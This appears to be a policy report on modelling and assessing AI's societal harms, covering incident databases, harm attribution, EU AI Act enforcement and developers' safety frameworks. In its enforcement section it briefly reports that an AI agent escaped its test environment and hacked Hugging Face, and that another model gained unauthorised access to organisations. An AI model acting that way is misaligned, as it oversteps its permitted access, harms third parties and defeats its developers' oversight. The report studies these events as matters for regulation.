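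*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to harm that does not require a sudden catastrophe. Its premise is that ordinary people have power partly because institutions need their work. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, whom they risk losing if they badly mistreat their people.

If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions need people less, even if no AI system seeks power. Firms that keep humans making decisions lose business to competitors that use AI, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them.

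Institutions also can't easily correct one another's failures. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become permanent, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

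The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have historically led to resistance, political movements and changes of course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition and AI-assisted surveillance to weaken it.

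Jedlička's objection is convincing against a smooth and inevitable decline. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because he expects major social conflict, which fear of advanced AI could set off before the technology arrives. It also doesn't refute the claim that people lose bargaining power when institutions stop needing their work. Assessors can test that claim against the share of US output paid to workers, which has been fairly stable for more than a century, so a sustained fall as firms adopt AI would be an early warning. Most of the path lies beyond a five-year assessment, but assessors can still track this share and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

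### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past assessments give some idea of how far to trust new ones. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had found no direct misuse in the public forums they monitored and only a few explicit plans. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill. The researchers cautioned that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

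The fears about GPT-2 itself therefore look exaggerated, although nobody knows how much misuse delaying its release prevented. Solaiman and colleagues' longer-term forecast was more accurate. They expected easy-to-use tools to give unskilled people, including malicious ones, access to language models. They couldn't say when this would happen, but ChatGPT provided that access three years later.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) draws on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, and they listed seven ways covert campaigns might change.

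| Possible change | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Doubtful |
| A larger role for hired firms | Some cases |
| Larger campaigns | Yes for output, seldom for audiences |
| Cheaper versions of existing tactics | Yes |
| New tactics, such as one-to-one chatbots | Effective in experiments, but little sign of covert use |
| More credible messages | In some cases, since news outlets published articles by invented journalists |
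| Campaigns that are harder to discover | Unknown, because nobody can count the ones that escaped notice |

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro said in a 2025 talk that only China and Russia were still launching new operations and that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda (summarised in CREST's *Disinformation*, 2025). OpenAI's report on an Iranian operation a year later suggests the first claim was too narrow. On hired firms, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described documents in which the Chinese company GoLaxy appeared to have profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress. Axios couldn't verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims.

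The most successful operation OpenAI has reported also shows how hard it is to credit AI with a campaign's success. In October 2026, the company banned accounts behind a Russian front organisation in Latin America. It rated the operation at level 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), whereas no operation it reported in May 2024 had scored above 2. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, seem to have researched much of what the front published, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Another elaborate Russian campaign, which OpenAI described in August, reached relatively small audiences.

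Goldstein and colleagues thus predicted the tools more accurately than their effects. They also said it was unknown when easy-to-use text generators would become publicly available, although ChatGPT had come out two months before they published.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety report from March 2023, warned that GPT-4 or its successors could automate some jobs and displace workers. It predicted that the effects would, over time, reach even work that requires years of education and experience, such as legal services. So far, though, the fall in hiring has mainly affected beginners. The system card gave no date or number, so almost any later rise in unemployment would have seemed to confirm its warning.

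All three assessments identified plausible mechanisms of harm but were much weaker on its timing and size. A useful forecast therefore needs a date, a quantity and a result that would prove it wrong.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. The Danish study of chatbots and pay, for example, appeared in 2026 with data that ended in 2024. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

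Suppose a safety rule costs $100 million a year and good evidence will take two years to collect, so adopting the rule now costs $200 million more than waiting. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a $10 billion harm during those two years, and the rule would prevent half of it. The expected benefit is $250 million, so acting early is worthwhile. If the chance were 3%, the expected benefit would be $150 million, and waiting would be better. The break-even probability is 4%, and assessors can rarely tell whether the actual probability is above or below that.

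Measures that impose little burden and also produce evidence are easier to justify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for starting with transparency laws and adding stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this naive given his own forecast, since he expects "powerful AI" within one or two years and governments move slowly. The criticism is fair if the forecast is right, because transparency alone prevents little harm. One compromise is to agree on the stricter rule now but have it take effect only if tests or incidents reach a stated level. Another is to give an early rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the evidence supports it.

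### Whether institutions set the pace

How long governments can wait depends partly on how quickly new AI abilities affect society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the slow pace of change in people and organisations will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology will. AI might speed up drug discovery, for instance, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. They want to reform such institutions rather than simply protect them, and they consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence.

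Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They write that many heads of AI companies hold this view, as do some of the industry's strongest critics. They also see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has advanced rapidly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could change the result.

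Those who expect faster disruption reply that past technologies are a poor guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that comparisons with ordinary technology understate what superintelligent AI may do and how urgently it needs to be governed. Kulveit and colleagues argue more specifically that if firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, disruption won't depend on slow organisations changing, because faster ones will replace them.

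For now, the speed of change seems to depend on the type of harm. In Denmark, chatbots spread through workplaces without much effect on pay or hours, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. But fraud doesn't require a clinical trial, a retrained workforce or a manager's approval, and neither did using Grok to undress people in photographs.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled both models for all customers within hours. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* presents the episode as a sign of how far institutions have fallen behind. The episode also shows that a government can stop a model quickly while one company controls it, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model.

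## Checking a path against incidents and usage data

Before a model is released, most of the numbers on a path to harm are estimates. After release, some people who use the model come to harm, and a few of those cases leave a record. An assessor can then check whether each step on the path happens, how often it happens, and whether people come to harm in ways the path leaves out.

A case that inspired a path can't also confirm it. For example, someone who drew the path to emotional dependence after reading the first lawsuits over deaths has to test it on later cases or on a different kind of data.

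### What each source can show

| Source | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | That a path has led to harm at least once, and who was hurt | Harms that nobody reported; how many people used the model safely |
| Developers' analyses of usage | How often people use a model in a certain way | What users did afterwards; use of downloaded models |
| Developers' threat reports | Which steps criminals and propagandists hand to a model | Offenders the company didn't catch; most effects on victims |
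| Surveys | How common an experience is, including among people who never used the model | Harms that people don't notice or won't admit |
| Field trials | Whether using the model caused a change | Rare harms, slow harms and newer models |
| Online forums | New uses that no researcher thought to ask about | How common those uses are |

These sources can seem to contradict one another because they count different things. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI analysis in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) cites a study in which up to a third of UK respondents had used AI for emotional support. Both figures could be right. If a woman sends 50 messages a week and one is about a quarrel with her sister, 2% of her messages are emotional, but a survey would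 count her among the people who have used AI for emotional support.

OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment shows the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the estimate is 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages. An assessor needs the share of users to estimate how many people a path could harm.

### Current counts of incidents

The largest count is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It contained about 19,533 entries in early December 2026, up from the 17,048 shown on an OECD page in mid-September, an increase of more than 30 a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that language models sort news stories into incidents, in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and hazards, in which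 it plausibly could.

The total is therefore not a count of harms. Entries dated 1 December include a plan to put a data centre into orbit and a warning that AI could make asset prices collapse. Two more appear to cover the same attack on Canadian government networks, and one of them also covers a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

The AI Incident Database is smaller because editors review what goes into it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, followed by influence operations, with 25. But 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents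 occur. Entry dates are also unreliable evidence of when harm occurred, since one case in the batch was a wrongful arrest in 2021.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* classifies 1,600 incidents by cause, type and severity. All of them come from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Some of the labels are also uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final consensus at least that well. This suggests, though from only ten incidents, that much of the difficulty comes from incomplete reports and from the judgement needed to rate severity.

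The databases also include incidents from developers' threat reports. Incident 1580, for example, is the campaign against American data centres that OpenAI attributed to accounts linked to China. An assessor who counted both the company's report and the database entry would count the same campaign twice.

### What 499 incidents had in common

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University examined individual cases. They combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection called AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative model was at fault. They left out the OECD's collection because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

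Two researchers read every case. They practised together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded what kind of output the system produced, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. The table ranks harms and causes separately, so entries in the same row are not necessarily related.

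| Most frequent harms | Incidents | Most frequent causes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | Malicious use | 198 |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 | Problems with how developers collected or used data | 86 |
| Loss of copyright or of rights to one's likeness | 69 | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| Spread of false beliefs | 68 | False statements by the model | 56 |

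Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. These included the subjects of deepfakes and magazine editors who received so many AI-written stories that they closed their submission pages. When users were harmed, the most common cause was a false statement by the model. Testing a model's accuracy therefore mainly protects its users, and an on-screen warning does not protect a person whose face someone else has put into a video.

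An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite. Most of the harm fell on the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. Part of the difference may come from method, since the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents.

The recorded incidents also differ sharply from the risks on expert lists. Of the 499 incidents, one involved job loss, one addiction, one over-reliance on AI, and two environmental harm. Yet the Delphi panel gave unemployment and environmental harm, among other risks, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even after mitigations. The experts were asked about the next five years, while the databases record the past, but the gap probably exists mainly because both databases define an incident as a single event. That definition fits a deepfake, which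 has a date and a victim, better than a gradual change such as a profession ceasing to train beginners.

Li and colleagues' numbers include some harm that may not have happened, because they coded the worst case when a report didn't make the outcome clear. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed this was the wrong decision. The study came before most of the lawsuits over deaths. Atherton's later batch has 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal dangers, but still only five on prices, employment and profiling.

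### An early signal on Reddit

Dai and colleagues tested whether public posts could reveal a slow change that incident databases miss. They collected 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from the three years to November 2025. Software grouped the posts by recurring themes without a preset list, and a language model labelled them. The researchers then checked whether each theme's share of posts began to rise or fall around the release of a new model.

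Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist (2,253) and posts about feeling attached to it (2,926) both began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Only 364 posts had both labels, so these were largely different experiences. Privacy worries were about twice as common in posts about therapy alone as in the average post. Among posts about attachment alone, 3.6% mentioned naming the chatbot and 6.2% discussed whether it was conscious, which were 4.5 and 3.5 times the average rates.

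The researchers also built a monitoring method, PuLSE, which compares each day's posts with a baseline and sends an alert when a theme has grown by more than a set amount. Its tests keep the overall probability of a false alarm below a fixed limit however long they run, whereas an ordinary statistical test repeated every day would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. When the researchers ran PuLSE on the old posts in order, it detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024, about six months before wide public discussion began in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update.

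The researchers ran this test after they knew which themes had mattered. A team watching in 2024 would have had to pick those themes out from many others and persuade someone to act. The method identified AI therapy before it was widely debated, but some newspapers had also written about it by late 2024.

The posts show what people find worth writing about, which can differ from what they do. Posts about programming became rarer over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT to write code had become ordinary. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male, white and educated than the general population. A post about attachment is not in itself a report of harm, and a fifth of the posts about therapy alone also described ChatGPT doing someone good. The study supports the step in the path to dependence where people grow attached to a chatbot, but it can't show how many of them then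 withdraw from friends.

Complaints about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 give some idea of how strongly people felt. In the week after the change, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about it (30.5%) involved emotional use, which makes up a far smaller share of messages. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that counting messages understates the impact. People who lost a companion may also be more likely to complain than people who lost help with spreadsheets.

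The choice of forum also matters. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Forums like these can show how people describe compulsive use, but not how common it is, because people go there when they are already worried.

### Whether the model caused the harm

The first step in attribution is to ask whether the harm would have happened, and been as bad, without the model. Often several causes had to act together. Li and colleagues describe cases in which lawyers gave courts citations that a chatbot had invented. The harm required both the model's false statement and the lawyer's failure to check it. It makes little sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%, since removing either cause would have prevented the whole harm.

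The question can also mislead when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a voter reads the same wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer and in an old leaflet. She would still be wrong if either one were removed, so the test counts neither as a cause. The assessor then has to ask what would have happened if both were removed.

In September 2026, the OECD added to its collection a Taiwanese fraud case in which a gang used voice-changing software and deepfakes to pose as women in romance scams. The gang took more than NT$900 million from over 20,000 people, or roughly NT$45,000 each, and the police arrested 57 suspects. These facts are fairly clear, but how much the scams depended on AI remains open. The entry describes the AI system's role as "pivotal", a judgment that a language model generated from news articles.

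Without the software, the gang might have sent only text messages, and some victims would have asked for a call and become suspicious. Or it might have used women to make the calls, which would have cost more but deceived people just as well. If 14,000 (an invented figure) of the 20,000 victims would have paid anyway, the software accounts for 6,000 victims and about NT$270 million. If the gang could easily have found women to call, the software accounts for much less. The gang's records could help estimate the software's effect if they show what each caller earned before and after the gang started using it.

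Such before-and-after comparisons will get harder as cases without AI become scarce. According to Jackson and colleagues, public trackers of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources have confirmed it. The workshop paper suggests that the only remaining baseline may eventually be an experiment in which some participants use a model for a task and others don't.

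### How a rare harm can fill a database

The number of entries for a harm depends on how often it happens and how likely each case is to be reported:

Entries = cases × chance that a case reaches the database

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Fake video of a celebrity | Costly mistake on a tax form after a chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in a year | 200 | 100,000 |
| Chance that a case reaches the database | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
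| Entries | 100 | 10 |

The fake videos look ten times as common as the tax mistakes, although the tax mistakes are actually 500 times as common. An assessor could correct for this by dividing the number of entries by the chance that a case gets reported, but that chance is usually unknown. If it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 for the tax mistakes, ten entries could represent anywhere from 10,000 to a million cases.

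Li and colleagues expect deepfake impersonation to be over-reported because it is sensational and easy to understand. They expect under-reporting where people hide their use of AI at work, or where companies find faults during development and have no duty to publish them. The number of entries also doesn't show how large the harms were. The Taiwanese fraud, with 20,000 victims, counts as one entry, as does a set of fake photographs that started a rumour about two South Korean actors.

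Trends in incident reports have the same weakness. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. They would have risen just as fast if the number of users had grown by half each year and the risk to each user had stayed the same. Journalists' attention also shifts. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share while others fade. The OECD also notes that incidents have recently fallen as a share of all news about AI.

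One remedy is to make it easier for people who fear the consequences to report failures. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which began because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators.

### Changing the numbers on a path

Data can update a probability properly only if the assessor knows how many people could have been harmed as well as how many were. Take the voter who receives a wrong registration deadline. Suppose an assessor's estimate of the chance that she then misses the real one is a Beta distribution, as in the fraud example, with α = 2 and β = 8. Its mean is 2/10, or 20%. Researchers then follow 50 randomly chosen people who received a wrong date and find that four missed the deadline. The assessor adds the four to α and the other 46 to β:

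(2 + 4) / (10 + 50) = 6/60 = 10%

The estimate halves and becomes much less uncertain. Four newspaper stories about voters who missed a deadline would not justify the same calculation, because nobody knows how many others received a wrong date and registered in time. Those stories would still show that the path is real, and they might reveal a missing step. The assessor should also write down the expected result (ten people in 50) before seeing the data, since a large gap between the expected and actual results may mean that the path itself is wrong.

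An absence of incidents is evidence too, but its strength depends on how visible the harm would be. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model causes some serious harm. If it did, a harm as visible as a public deepfake would produce five reports a year on average, while a hidden one, such as a gradual loss of skill, would produce 0.1. With independent reports, the chance of seeing none in a year is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the visible harm and e⁻⁰·¹, or 90%, for the hidden one. After a year without reports, Bayes' theorem gives:

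Visible harm: (0.5 × 0.007) / (0.5 × 0.007 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.7%

Hidden harm: (0.5 × 0.905) / (0.5 × 0.905 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47.5%

A year without reported incidents nearly rules out a harm that people would readily notice, but it is very little evidence against a hidden one. Assessors have to measure slow harms directly, for instance by testing the skills of the same junior lawyers every year with their AI tools switched off.

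Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted events, more than a fixed schedule, to prompt such updates. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would be a reason to revise. To catch failed assumptions, the assessor has to keep a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them. If the estimate for voters assumes that the chatbot shows an official date beside its answer, somebody has to notice when a redesign of the app removes that date.

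## What the law requires and what developers publish

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that release the most advanced general-purpose models without assessing and reducing what EU law calls systemic risks. Most of these companies have signed the *Code of Practice*, which sets out the assessment step by step. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and a company that hasn't signed must show another way that it meets the same duties.

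### The Code's procedure

Suppose a developer is about to put a new model in its chatbot, and over the next two years the model will lead more and more lonely users to talk to it instead of to their friends. The table shows how the Code applies to this case.

| Step | What a signatory must do | In the dependence case |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | List possible risks and decide which are systemic | Public mental health is among the Code's examples, but the developer decides whether dependence qualifies |
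| Write scenarios | Develop an "appropriate" number, in appropriate detail | A user talks to the chatbot every night and stops calling friends |
| Gather outside information | Use sources such as research, incident databases, expert panels and surveys | Trials of chatbot use; interviews with heavy users |
| Evaluate the model | Run rigorous tests, including open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour | Long simulated conversations; a trial with real users |
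| Model the risk | Specify the pathways by which the harm could come about | The steps from flattery to longer use and lost friendships |
| Estimate the risk | State its probability and severity, in numbers or words | "Likely, moderate harm", or a full probability distribution |
| Monitor after release | Collect evidence about the model's effects and give outside evaluators access | Count the users who talk for hours a day |
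| Decide | Compare the risk with criteria set in advance | Release the model, restrict it, change it or hold it back |

At the modelling step, signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice, which it defines as what the developers of such models accept as best. The Code names no modelling method, so one company could submit an event tree with a probability on every branch, another could submit two pages of prose, and both could argue that they had complied. A formula that works for fraud would be useless for dependence, which is a reason to leave the method open, but the Code could have listed acceptable methods for each type of risk, as it lists examples of tests.

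Developers also write their own criteria for an acceptable risk. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. For dependence, the developer could use another kind of criterion, such as a maximum share of users who show signs of it. It has to justify the choice and leave a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

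The results go into a Model Report, which the developer normally sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The developer publishes only a summary, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have 10 days if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model led to a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. A suicide after months of conversations could therefore trigger a report, but a gradual rise in loneliness probably wouldn't, because there is no particular event.

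### Enforcement since August

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. It can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to the source code if necessary), and require changes or a recall. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "compliance dialogues", and it keeps these powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

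The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered both safety and copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

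The AI Office's best-known requests concern break-ins by AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

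Getting from a request for information to a fine takes much more work, and the AI Office has few people to do it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. With so few staff, the AI Office will probably concentrate on sudden, visible failures and could take a long time to address slow social harms.

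### Other laws and the dependence case

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, applies to the service people use rather than the model behind it. On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with this designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, these include assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections.

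It is unclear whether these duties cover ordinary conversations. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no search. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. The answer matters for dependence because people grow attached to a chatbot through conversation rather than search.

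California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. If dependence on a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides in a year, they would count as 500 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

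New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it concerns catastrophes, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

| Law | Must the developer assess a slow rise in dependence? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, through the Code | Only if the developer judges the risk to be systemic |
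| Digital Services Act | Yes for ChatGPT, if the duties cover ordinary conversations; no for a companion app below 45 million EU users |
| SB 53 | No |
| RAISE Act | No |

Under the Code, a developer has a plausible reason to leave dependence out of its risk assessment. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and many people became attached to GPT-4o, which newer models had already overtaken. The AI Office could reply that newer chatbots are more absorbing because they remember months of conversation. The DSA is a better fit for dependence because it doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced models.

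Some rules require no risk estimate. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and enforcement of this ban also began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the subject's consent from 2 December 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A ban suits sexual deepfakes because the harm is obvious and the product has little legitimate use. It is less suitable for dependence, since the same conversations may help one user and harm another. The amendment also postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027.

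### How safety frameworks score on risk modelling

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so a company that promises little has little to violate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%.

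The criteria for risk modelling cover whether a company maps how a model could lead to harm, feeds the results of adversarial testing into those maps, ranks scenarios by severity and probability, and has outsiders check the work. Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the rest between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework links each catastrophic outcome, including widespread economic damage from scams, to a threat scenario. xAI describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or a severity score for any of its risk models.

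A high score here is weak evidence about harms outside the modelled scenarios. xAI came second, and within months its chatbot was editing photographs to undress women when users asked. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies promised in writing rather than what they did. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card (a public report on a model's tests and limits) that its framework had led people to expect. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third overall, so readers may want to discount that result. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

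The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks both let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, the marginal risk from its own model would be small. This reasoning is correct for one company's decision, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

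### What model reports cover

Developers also publish reports on individual models, which cover more societal risks than the frameworks do. Google's November 2025 safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment and harmful manipulation. For manipulation, Google measured how much conversations with the model changed people's beliefs and compared the result with a capability threshold. It didn't estimate how many people would have such conversations outside a study or what they might lose.

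OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, traces paths to harm for biological weapons. In one, the model helps a novice make a known agent, and in another it helps an expert create a new one. The card also covers false statements, bias, sycophancy and replies about self-harm, but for these it reports test results without tracing a path to harm. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is similar. It discusses threat models for weapons, while its sections on political bias, child safety and sycophancy mostly report how the model behaved in tests.

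These tests can show that a new model flatters people less than the old one, but they don't show whether the new model's users are seeing their friends less. To find that out, a developer would also need data on how people use the model, which it has, and on the rest of their lives, which it mostly lacks.

### An open pipeline for evidence

Outsiders can repeat some of these tests. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, collected 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the four risks the Code specifies. They ran the items on 18 models and published the code, data and results.

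A model may have seen public test questions during training, so the researchers didn't count its answers to the original wording. They rephrased each request, changed its tone, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed the request in a simulated job, with instructions, documents and pressure to finish a task. They scored each model's safety from 0 to 100, using either the average over all versions of an item or the worst answer to each item.

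Using the worst-case score instead of the average can change how models compare. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 49. Across the 18 models, worst-case scores were between 14 and 37 points lower than the averages. The worst case is more informative for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can keep rewording a request will eventually find the weak answer. The average may be closer to what ordinary users experience, since they usually ask once.

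The dashboard also lets users count capability as a source of risk:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. In an invented example, a capable model has s = 90 and c = 60, and a weaker one has s = 70 and c = 20. With w = 0, the capable model leads 90 to 70. With w = 0.5, it scores 60 and the weaker one scores about 75. The ranking therefore depends on a value judgement, which is built into most leaderboards but not shown.

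The index is weakest on manipulation, the part most relevant to society. In a small sample of reworded items, a human reviewer found that 83% still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the 24 items on manipulation did. Emmerson and colleagues warn that the index measures neither systemic risk as a whole nor legal compliance. Users may miss this, since only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what the scores don't represent. Like other benchmarks, the index can inform only the first steps on a path to harm, and it has no category for dependence.

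### Who should assess

The case for leaving assessment to developers is that they know the model best. They can test versions they never release, see how people use the product, and fix problems before they hurt anyone. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and outsiders who test for dangerous knowledge could leak it.

But developers lose money when an assessment delays a release, and their frameworks contain few checks on the incentive to avoid such delays. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of internal audit in seven of the 12 frameworks, and no company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Outsiders may not hear about a failure. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog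 post.

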